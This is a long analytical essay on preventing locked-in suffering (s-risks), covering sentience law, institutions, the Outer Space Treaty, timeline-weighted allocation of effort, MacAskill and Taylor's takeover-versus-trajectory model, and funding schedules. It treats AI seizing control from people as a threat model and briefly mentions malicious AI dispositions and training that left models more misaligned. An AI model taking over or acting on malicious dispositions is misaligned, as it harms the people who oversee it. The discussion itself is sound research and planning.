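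Lawmakers can protect animals before scientists agree on whether those animals are sentient. In 2021, a team at the London School of Economics reviewed over 300 studies of sentience in animals such as crabs and octopuses. The following year, the UK Parliament included these animals in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act. The Act set up a committee to assess whether ministers take animals' welfare into account, and it lets ministers add other invertebrates without a new Act.

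A similar arrangement could let protection for digital minds grow with the evidence. However, the British law passed quickly partly because it cost industry little. The government said it would not directly affect fishing or restaurants.

### Institutions that resist cruel or reckless leaders

Rozas reports that Baumann favours gradual moves from presidential to parliamentary systems, which he thinks may make conflict and instability less likely. Parliaments can usually remove a prime minister more easily than a legislature can remove a president, which would help against malevolent leaders.

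DiGiovanni adds that political systems built on compromise can give weight to a minority that cares about powerless beings. In 2006, for example, the Dutch Party for the Animals won two of 150 seats in parliament with under 2% of the vote. In a system where only the largest party in each district wins a seat, it would probably have won none.

Reforms of this kind can take a decade even in a small, stable democracy. A royal commission in New Zealand recommended proportional representation in 1986, voters approved it in 1993, and the country held its first election under it in 1996. A country whose constitution is harder to amend could take much longer, or never reform.

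Older safeguards may also fail against new technology. A parliament's power to dismiss a prime minister does little if machine police keep following the prime minister's orders after the dismissal. Reformers would therefore have to combine changes to elections and constitutions with rules about who can command AI systems.

### What the Outer Space Treaty leaves open

The main international law on space is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined. It forbids them to claim territory in space, place weapons of mass destruction in orbit, or build military bases on the Moon and other celestial bodies. Governments must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, and each keeps legal control of the objects it has registered. The treaty is not limited to the Solar System, so it would also cover a probe sent to another star.

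The Outer Space Treaty has no rules on self-copying machines, on how settlers should divide a planet's resources, or on how a settlement must treat the minds it creates. Governments disagree about whether companies may own what they mine, which US law has allowed since 2015. No international body enforces the treaty, and a country can leave on a year's notice. Its system of supervision would also fail over interstellar distances, because a government could remain legally responsible for a settlement 40 light years away but have no practical way to stop abuse there.

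Diplomats finished the Outer Space Treaty within ten years of the first satellite, when very few countries could reach orbit. The Moon Agreement of 1979, which called for international control of mining, attracted fewer than 20 countries, and the United States, Russia and China stayed out. These cases suggest that countries agree more easily before they know who would profit from having no rules. If so, negotiators should start well before space settlement is profitable.

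A single government could, for example, use its launch licences to require every self-copying machine to carry a receiver for a shutdown command. Such a rule might take months instead of decades, but operators could avoid it by launching from another country.

### How fast a research community can grow

All this work needs people who understand both the risks and the institutions. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) estimates that the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, has grown by 10–25% a year. If a field grows at an annual rate *g*, its size after *t* years is (1 + *g*)<sup>*t*</sup> times its starting size.

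| Growth per year | After 3 years | After 8 years | After 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times | 2.1 times | 4.6 times |
| 15% | 1.5 times | 3.1 times | 9.4 times |
| 25% | 2.0 times | 6.0 times | 36 times |

A field of 20 researchers would therefore have between 27 and 39 after three years, in 2029, and between 92 and about 710 after 16 years, in 2042. If growth started five years later, the field would be about a third as large at any later date if it grew by 25% a year, or about 60% as large if it grew by 10%.

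Training time and departures limit that growth. If each researcher trains one newcomer every four years and nobody leaves, the field grows by 25% a year. If 10% leave each year, growth falls to 15%, and after 16 years the field is about nine times its original size instead of 36 times. Newcomers also need salaries, and donors may lose interest in a danger that never seems to arrive. Forethought warns that a movement might fizzle out, drift from its original values or lose its money.

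The historical rate is also only a rough guide to research on s-risks. Effective altruism includes popular causes such as global health, while s-risk research is grim and abstract and offers few jobs. The field is so small that two departures, like those at the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2025, can undo a year's growth.

### Whether the effects would last

Rozas describes Baumann's own worry that the many other people trying to shape the future could erase the effects of any work against s-risks. If a campaign changed public attitudes but lost 5% of its remaining effect each year, about 44% of the effect would be left after 16 years and 8% after 50.

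DiGiovanni replies that an effect need not last forever if it helps determine which persistent state the world enters. A change in attitudes would only have to last until people made the decisive choices, because lock-in could then preserve humane values as firmly as cruel ones. If people made those choices in 2033, about 70% of the effect of a 2026 campaign would remain.

Broad campaigns achieve little in seven years. By the time most people cared about digital minds, a few leaders or AI developers might already have locked in the values that mattered. In that case, it would have been better to persuade those few people directly. In the slow history, campaigners have decades to change public opinion, but their opponents could use the same time to reverse any change.

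### What people could hurry and what they must start now

Expiry dates for personhood laws and conditions on launch licences need only a few willing legislators or officials. Lawyers could draft a cruelty law for digital minds now and have it ready for when the public is paying attention. The British review of crabs and octopuses suggests that experts could assess the evidence on a new kind of AI within months, if a government asked them to. Capable AI could speed up such reviews, though people would have to check it for bias about its own sentience.

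Experienced researchers, public attitudes and trust between rival governments are much harder to develop quickly. Forethought points out that some work for long timelines loses value if delayed, such as supporting candidates for state or junior national office, who may need years to reach positions of real influence. Outreach to students has a similar delay. To have 15 years' experience of these problems by 2042, someone has to start by 2027.

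## Dividing effort when the date is unknown

AI might automate its own development within a few years or only after decades. People trying to prevent locked-in suffering have to divide their effort between these possibilities. They need to consider more than the odds of each, because the same work may achieve far more on one timeline than on another.

### Probability times leverage

*Leverage* is how much a unit of preventive effort changes the outcome, given a particular timeline. The general rule is to weight each timeline by its probability times the leverage of effort in it:

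weight = P(timeline) × leverage

Suppose a donor gives short timelines a 30% chance and long ones 70%, ignoring the dates in between. The donor estimates that spending $1 million on improving how AI companies train their models would lower the chance of locked-in suffering by 6 in a million if timelines are short, and that spending the same sum on a campaign for new laws would lower it by 2 in a million if timelines are long. Weighted by probability, these reductions are 1.8 in a million (0.3 × 6) and 1.4 in a million (0.7 × 2), so preparing for short timelines is worth more effort even though they are less than half as likely.

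Now suppose the donor finds a better project for long timelines, a training programme whose graduates will train others. It would lower the risk by 4 in a million if timelines are long. This doubles the weight of long timelines to 2.8, so they now deserve more effort than short ones.

At these odds, short timelines take priority only if effort aimed at them has more than 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3 times the leverage of effort aimed at longer ones. If the donor gave short timelines a 10% chance, that effort would need more than nine times the leverage.

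The split also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If each doubling of effort on a timeline brings the same extra benefit, effort is best divided in proportion to the weights. Short timelines would then get 56% of the effort in the first case and 39% in the second. If returns did not diminish at all, everything should go to the timeline with the higher weight. A donor who is small compared with the field faces nearly constant returns, and should fund whichever side everyone else has neglected.

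Some projects help on both timelines, so their expected benefit is the sum of the benefits on each, weighted by probability. Research into which AI systems can suffer might lower the risk by 4 in a million on short timelines and 3 in a million on long ones, an expected reduction of 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.3 in a million. That is more than the expected reduction from either the work with companies or the training programme if each of those helps on only one timeline, although the research is not the best choice on either.

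### Three scenarios from MacAskill and Taylor

In January 2026, Forethought published a comparison of leverage on different timelines by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor. They call it a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They consider three dates by which AI might fully automate AI R&D, and leave aside how likely each one is.

| | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2035 | By the end of 2045 |
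|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets there first | Very likely a current American front-runner | Probably an American company or government project, possibly China | The United States or China, about equally likely |
| The world at that point | Much like today's, with no binding treaties on AI | Governments and companies have had a decade to get used to AI | AI is deeply integrated into the economy |
| Progress afterwards | Fast, and driven mainly by software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |
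| People working on AI safety | Have money, but too little time to spend most of it well | Have had more time to train researchers and start projects | Know much more, but may lack good ways to spend money |

MacAskill and Taylor distinguish two ways to improve the long-term future. *Takeover impact* comes from making it less likely that AI seizes control from people. *Trajectory impact* comes from making the future better if AI does not, for example by preventing coups. If *q* is the chance of avoiding takeover and *V* is the value of the future when people do avoid it, then

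takeover impact = (increase in *q*) × *V*

trajectory impact = *q* × (increase in *V*)

People who work on preventing AI takeover should therefore care about how good the future would otherwise be, because preventing a takeover achieves little if a dictator seizes power instead. Since improvements to the future's trajectory matter only if AI does not take over, the people working on them should also care about preventing takeover.

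To estimate *V*, MacAskill and Taylor assume that nearly all the value of the future lies in outcomes close to the best possible. Reaching such an outcome requires clearing several hurdles. The table shows their guesses of the chance of clearing each one, assuming no AI takeover, with Taylor's first and MacAskill's second.

| Hurdle | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of under 20 people controls nearly everything | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
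| No other catastrophe, such as a great war | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Enough of those in power have good enough values | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with people who disagree | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as the note gives it | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

On these figures, the future is worth about 30–50% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, and 55–90% more than if it comes in 2045. The top of the second range looks like a mistake, because Taylor's four guesses for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. Correcting this would reduce her gap between 2035 and 2045 from 93% to 75%.

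They see 2027 as worse than 2035 mainly because sudden progress could let a tiny group seize power. Taylor puts the risk of a coup at 22% if the United States dominates in 2027, but 7% if it dominates in 2045. They see the greater influence of authoritarian governments as a disadvantage of 2045. MacAskill thinks the United States has a 95% chance of winning the race in 2027 and only 50% in 2045. This assumes that today's differences between the American and Chinese governments will still exist in 20 years, which nobody can know.

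MacAskill's estimates are three to five times lower than Taylor's, mostly because he doubts that many people's values would lead them to a near-best future. Both still rank 2035 first, but their agreement is weak confirmation because they worked on the question together. They also say they could easily have ranked 2027 first with a slightly different model or on another day.

### Which work suits which date

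Someone trying to prevent takeover should focus on 2027 rather than 2035 only if they could reduce the risk in 2027 by 29% more (on Taylor's figures) or 54% more (on MacAskill's). For example, if they could remove one percentage point of risk in 2035, they would need to remove about 1.3 points in 2027 on Taylor's figures, or about 1.5 on MacAskill's.

MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately plausibly meet this condition. Donors may not, because new projects cannot absorb tens of billions of dollars within a year or two. A slower transition might also let donors hire almost unlimited numbers of AI systems as researchers that people can control. They conclude that work against takeover has the most leverage if AI R&D is two to ten years from full automation, with the figure nearer two for direct work and nearer ten for funding.

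For trajectory work, they favour timelines of more than ten years. They expect the chance of avoiding takeover to rise as society has more time to prepare. They are unsure whether improving the future gets easier or harder, so they base their preference on the higher chance of avoiding takeover.

Their reason for being unsure matters for work on digital minds. People concerned about AI safety now have close ties to the leading companies, which makes those companies more likely to consider an unusual concern such as digital sentience. If a government took over the leading project, or the lead moved to China, much of that influence would disappear. The arguments would improve with more time, but fewer of the people in charge might listen to them.

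Even a correct comparison of leverage would not settle which year to prepare for, because the choice also depends on how likely each year is. Suppose a researcher could remove 1.6 points of takeover risk in 2027 or one point in 2035. With MacAskill's probabilities, these are worth 1.6 × 0.044 = 0.070 and 1 × 0.068 = 0.068, so preparing for 2027 is worth slightly more. If the researcher thinks 2035 is twice as likely, preparing for 2035 is clearly worth more.

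### If the aim is to prevent suffering

The calculation of *V* assigns roughly zero value to human extinction, to a dictatorship that tortures people forever, and to every future in which AI takes over. Someone focused on suffering cannot accept this, because some of these futures contain almost no suffering and others contain an enormous amount. The extension below is not MacAskill and Taylor's, and its numbers are invented.

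Let *N* be the suffering to expect if people keep control and *T* the suffering to expect if AI takes over. Total expected suffering is then

*qN* + (1 − *q*)*T*

The second term is the one missing from MacAskill and Taylor's model. Preventing a takeover replaces *T* with *N*, so reducing the chance of takeover by an amount *d* reduces expected suffering by *d*(*T* − *N*). The second term also accounts for work that reduces *T* itself, such as training methods that prevent malicious dispositions and ways of bargaining that make threats less destructive.

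Suppose *T* is highest in 2027, because companies will have had little time to learn how to prevent malice. Suppose also that *N* is high in 2027 and 2045, for the reasons MacAskill and Taylor give to expect worse human rulers on those timelines.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI takeover | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Suffering if AI takes over (*T*) | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Suffering if people keep control (*N*) | 60 | 30 | 60 |
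| Suffering prevented by cutting the chance of takeover by one point | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Suffering prevented by cutting *T* by 10% | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Suffering prevented by cutting *N* by 10% | 4.2 | 2.4 | 5.4 |

Preventing takeover matters most in 2035, as in MacAskill and Taylor's model. Making AI systems less cruel matters most in 2027, when they are most likely to end up in charge, while making human rule less cruel matters most in 2045 and least in 2035. The order changes because the two goals value bad futures differently. Someone who wants a near-best future has less reason to save a bad one, but a bad future contains more suffering that reformers could remove.

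The table assumes that people could achieve the same 10% cut on every timeline. A campaign to change public attitudes might achieve only a 1% cut by 2027, which would reduce its 4.2 to 0.42. Work on the dispositions of AI systems is faster, so it is much less likely to have this problem.

The value of preventing takeover is even more sensitive to the assumptions. An AI that took over might leave nobody to suffer, whereas people who kept control might run vast industries that use animals or digital workers. If *T* were only 50 on every timeline, preventing takeover would slightly increase expected suffering in 2027 and 2045. Almost everyone would still have other strong reasons to prevent a takeover, but people who specialise in s-risks would have a reason to leave most of that work to others.

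Most people care about both good futures and suffering. If *w* is how heavily they weigh a unit of suffering, reducing the chance of takeover by *d* is worth

*d*[*V* + *w*(*T* − *N*)]

This gives MacAskill and Taylor's ranking when *w* is small. If *w* is large, the ranking depends almost entirely on guesses about *T* and *N*, which nobody has estimated separately for each timeline.

### Why effort might be worth more early or late

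If AI comes soon, few people will have worked on the problem, so each of them makes more difference. They can also plan better, because they know which companies lead the field and roughly how those companies train their models. And there may be more risk left for them to reduce, because governments may have done less about it. MacAskill and Taylor point out that if governments will deal with most of a risk anyway, less remains for anyone else to reduce.

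People can also prepare for an early date first and a later one afterwards. Suppose 20 researchers think AI R&D will become fully automated at the start of either 2030 or 2042. If all of them spend the three years from 2027 preparing for the early date, they put in 60 researcher-years. If full automation doesn't arrive in 2030, they still have 240 researcher-years left to prepare for 2042. If they prepare for 2042 first, they can't go back and prepare for 2030. But the argument fails for work that extra people cannot speed up, such as training senior researchers.

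In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord explains that direct work on a distant danger may be wasteful because people are "nearsighted" about time. They might spend a decade on the wrong risk, on the wrong part of the right one, or on a problem that mainstream researchers would have solved anyway. Ord thought specific research done early could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

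But some kinds of work are better done early. The sooner a movement corrects its course, the less effort it wastes. Skills and well-run organisations are useful for longer if they are developed sooner, and a movement's growth compounds. Ord suggested that an hour of early movement building might produce a hundred hours of later work, although growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it collapse. He was least certain about research that has to go through many stages in order, where examples from business suggested starting only a couple of years early.

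Ord's advice depended on having plenty of time. He used a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, which was 26 years away in 2014. If only a few years are left, the same reasoning favours direct work. But in July 2026, Ord told Wiblin that AGI could easily be more than a decade away and that AI improving itself probably would not set off an intelligence explosion.

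Nearsightedness is especially serious for s-risks because researchers disagree about which ones are even plausible. But it affects some work more than others. Nobody today can say how a settlement around another star might go wrong, but researchers can already measure whether a training method makes a model malicious.

### How quickly to spend money

Money that a donor saves can grow, but it may come too late. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, calculate the best rate of spending for a single funder who controls all the money that the effective altruism community has set aside for AI risk. In its simplest form, their model has two equations:

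d*M*/d*t* = *rM* − *x*

d*R*/d*t* = *x*<sup>*η*</sup>

*M* is the funder's money, *r* the interest rate, *x* the spending per year, and *R* the stock of research. *η* is below 1, so returns diminish. At their guess of 0.3, doubling the spending adds only 23% more research. If AGI arrives when the stock is *R*, the chance of success is

*Q* = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*l*(*R* − *R*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>)

*R*<sub>0</sub> is the amount of research that gives an even chance of success, and *l* sets how sharply that chance rises around *R*<sub>0</sub>. The funder chooses the spending that gives the highest average chance of success across the possible arrival dates of AGI. The user can define success however they choose, including as the prevention of s-risks caused by AI. The full model adds a second stock, influence over AI developers.

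Cook and Corlouer's results for average spending from 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's money each year, are roughly as follows.

| Difficulty of success | Median date for AGI of 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

They estimated that the community was spending at most 3%. The right schedule matters most when time is short. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, it improves the result by 39% for a problem of medium difficulty with AGI in 2030, but by less than 2% for a hard problem with AGI in 2050.

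The S-shaped curve for success explains why some people focus on a timeline they consider unlikely. A little more research raises the chance of success, *Q*, in proportion to *Q*(1 − *Q*), which is 0.25 when *Q* is 50% but about 0.05 when it is 5%. If the chance of success is 5% on short timelines and 50% on long ones, the same research raises it about five times as much on long ones.

Cook and Corlouer find that this seldom justifies saving money for long timelines when AGI will probably come soon. It can if success is currently unlikely but within reach after a few decades of work, the risk of other catastrophes is low, and influence will either stay affordable or not matter much.

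The opposite bet is to spend quickly on short timelines despite expecting long ones. This makes sense if influence is essential and will soon fade or become expensive. They estimate that half of any influence over developers is lost within about three years, and that buying influence eventually costs 50 times what it did in 2015. If these estimates are right, the Center on Long-Term Risk's proposals to AI companies will have more effect when companies hear them shortly before the relevant decisions.

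Many of the model's roughly 40 inputs are guesses. Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each, and sometimes no more. He and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is that it handles research by outsiders poorly, especially for long timelines. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a rival model in which the best spending rate stays at or below 5% a year even if AGI comes soon. It also concludes that short timelines probably call for faster spending, but the gap between 5% and 35% is too large for a donor to rely on either figure.

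In the model, unspent money grows smoothly, which leaves out the risk of a sudden loss. Of the $32.3 billion that Cook and Corlouer counted in the effective altruism community, $17 billion was the estimated fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried. That fortune vanished the following month, when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed.

Charities that work on s-risks have little to save. The Center on Long-Term Risk aims to hold only 12 months of reserves, so the choice between spending and saving falls mainly on its donors.

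### When an intervention is ready

Acting immediately can also do harm. In its plans for 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk announced research on *strategic readiness*, which means understanding when and how an intervention would reliably reduce s-risks. The method includes "nearcasting", or working out how events might unfold if advanced AI arrived in a world much like today's. Researchers then model what an intervention would do in each scenario and identify the conditions under which it should go ahead.

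In *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, DiGiovanni calls an intervention robust if the case for it does not depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate, particularly unforeseen ways it could backfire. He separates two tests, which he credits to Anni Leskelä. The test of *outcome robustness* is whether changing what the intervention targets would be good overall. The test of *implementation robustness* is whether the intervention would change its target as intended without doing other harm.

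Reducing spite in AI systems seems to do well on the first test, since it is hard to see who would be worse off. The second test is more difficult. In Jose and Stastny's work, documents meant to protect models from learning bad behaviour left them more misaligned. Moral circle expansion struggles even with the first test, because success could lead people to create more digital minds that suffer.

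Waiting for evidence is often worthwhile. Suppose, for example, that an intervention has a 65% chance of preventing 10 units of suffering and a 35% chance of backfiring and causing 15. Acting now would prevent an average of 0.65 × 10 − 0.35 × 15 = 1.25 units. If a year of study would show whether the intervention works, people could go ahead only in the good case, which would raise the average to 0.65 × 10 = 6.5 units. Even with a 50% chance that the opportunity disappears during that year, waiting would prevent an average of 3.25 units. Acting now is better only if that chance is above about 81%.

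DiGiovanni worries that nobody knows whether the chance of a backfire is 35%. If it could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, the average result of acting now could be anything from 5 units prevented to 5 units caused. The calculation then can't establish whether acting now does more good than harm, and people should look for an intervention whose value does not depend on that number, or for research that would narrow it down.

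In 2026, the Center planned to study when its work on personas and bargaining would be safe to implement, how it could backfire, and which developments would show that it was time to implement it. Sensible conditions for implementing safe Pareto improvements might be that models can explain the idea correctly and still apply it after further training, and that a company is about to let them negotiate with other AI systems. Later training could undo the change if a company acted much earlier, and surrogate goals might no longer work if it waited too long.

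People can do most of the preparation before any of these conditions holds. *Planning and Preparedness* describes work at the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, part of the American research organisation RAND. It reports a common finding that the tools and plans for a crisis must exist long before it arrives. RAND is also looking for "no regret" investments, which benefit society whether or not a new risk appears. Better tests for malicious dispositions in AI would probably qualify, because companies could use them on ordinary products.

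Preparation is worth more if a clear warning comes. Cook and Corlouer consider a "fire alarm" that gives the funder the exact date AGI will arrive. If the funder has six months' notice and can spend 10% of the money in that time, the model's measure of success rises by 36%. With a year's notice and 20% of the money, it rises by 56%. Real warnings would be much less clear, and last-minute money would achieve little if nobody had decided in advance what to buy.

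### Signals for changing course

A group could agree on its warning signs in advance so that it does not explain them away when they appear. The signs below use measurements that already exist or that someone could start making. The thresholds are suggestions.

| Signal | Position in 2026 | Move effort to short-run work if | Move effort to long-run work if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research that AI leads | 26% at Anthropic in August, by its own rating | Outside assessors confirm more than half at a leading company | The share barely changes for a year |
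| Research judgment | METR's staff found none of the AI tests that models designed useful | METR regularly adopts tests that models design | Results are no better by the end of 2028 |
| Reliability on real work | OpenAI's 80% time horizon is about 16 minutes | It doubles twice within a year | It stays below 30 minutes until 2029 |
| Humanoid robots | About 10,000 a year, not yet very useful | Factories buy over 100,000 a year and keep them running for months between repairs | Production stalls or buyers return to specialised machines |
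| People needed to keep AI running | Tens of millions, by Cotra's guess | A proper count falls by half within two years | The count stays level |

Reliability, research judgment and AI's share of research bear on when AI could take over AI R&D. Robots and the number of necessary workers bear on how long people could still refuse to cooperate after that. If AI research sped up while robots stalled, there would be fewer years left for training the first powerful systems, but there might still be decades to pass laws and organise workers. A group should then speed up its work with companies while continuing the slower work on laws and organising.

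Suppose the donor who gave short timelines a 30% chance learns that AI leads more than half of the research at a leading company, and thinks this is three times as likely on short timelines as on long ones. The odds go from 30:70 to 90:70, so the chance of short timelines rises to 56%. With leverage of 6 on short timelines and 4 on long ones, the share of effort that should go to short timelines rises from 39% to 66%. If a second company reports the same thing a month later, the donor should not triple the odds again, because both reports probably reflect the same underlying progress.

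Each year that passes without full automation is also evidence about when it will come. Someone might give MacAskill and Taylor's three dates for it chances of 15%, 45% and 40%. If 2027 then ends without full automation, the chances of the other two dates rise to 53% and 47%. The 2027 scenario would need no more preparation, though people who had worked on it could use most of their skills on the next one.

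Other events change how much work can achieve without changing the timeline. If the main AI companies adopted the Center's proposals on bargaining, another dollar spent promoting them would achieve little. If a legislature opened hearings on the treatment of digital minds, a lawyer with a draft ready might achieve more in a month than in the previous ten years. If a government took control of the leading AI project, researchers with contacts at the companies might need to start again with officials, even if AI was only a year from automating its own development.
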